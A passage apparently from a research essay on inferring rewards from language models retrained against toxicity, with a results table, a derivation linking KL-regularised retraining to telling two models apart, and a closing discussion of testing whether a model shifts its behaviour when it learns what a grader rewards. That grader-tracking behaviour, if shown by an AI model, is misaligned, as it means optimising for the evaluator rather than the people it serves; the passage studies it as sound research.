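| Maximum margin | Does not use them | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum margin | With labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum margin | Without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy | Does not use them | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy | With labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy | Without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues' measurements show that the version without labels is the least faithful to the true reward, though they describe it as the most faithful. It is the best at sorting toxic texts from harmless ones, but its scores are further from the true reward than those of the standard methods. A reward can classify texts well and still be wrong about how much better one text is than another.

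They also prove that stricter demands on the difficult pairs leave fewer possible rewards. Any additional constraint does this, even a mistaken one, so the smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. The retrained model's text is usually less toxic than the original's, but not always. When it is more toxic, the true reward scores the original's text higher, so the method would treat the pair as a failure and push the inferred reward away from the true one.

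Retraining a model with the inferred failure-aware reward reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for a standard method and 4% for the true reward. This advantage depended on having enough pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic text. With too few, the method did no better than standard methods and sometimes did worse.

### An aim or a summary of outputs?

Both studies pair a text from the model before retraining with one from the model after it. They treat each pair as a choice, although no model compared the two texts and picked one. The inferred reward therefore describes how retraining changed the model's output, and calling it the model's aim requires a further argument.

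For this kind of retraining, we can work out exactly how the change in output relates to the reward. The retraining maximises the reward R minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength λ. If it succeeds completely, the probabilities of a text o before and after retraining satisfy

R(o) = λ log(π_after(o) / π_before(o)) + a constant for each prompt.

Now suppose someone shows us a pair of texts and asks which came from the retrained model. The probability that it was o⁺ is

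1 / (1 + exp(−(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)) / λ)).

Bou and colleagues use this formula for a preference, with α = 1/λ. Inferring the reward is therefore the same calculation as learning to tell the two models apart.

If we know the retraining took this form, the calculation can recover the reward the designers used, up to a constant for each prompt. That could help an outside auditor who does not know what a company rewarded. But the calculation also gives a reward for any other pair of models that can write the same texts. If someone retrained a model by having it copy children's books, the calculation would give a reward for sounding like a children's book, although the training used no reward. Similarly, the myopic reward can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability.

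The inferred reward also cannot show whether a model avoids toxic text because such text hurts people, because a grader penalises it, or because certain words have become less likely. All three explanations fit the same pairs of texts. Retraining another model with the inferred reward does not distinguish between them either, because a reward that only summarised the first model's outputs well would work equally well for retraining.

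Contrastive belief updates come closer to showing an aim, because they change what the model believes about the grader and then test whether its behaviour changes to match. A model that had only become less likely to use certain words would have no reason to change its behaviour when it learned that the grader now rewarded something else. A similar experiment could test the models retrained by Bou and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues, if models that small can acquire such beliefs and act on them.
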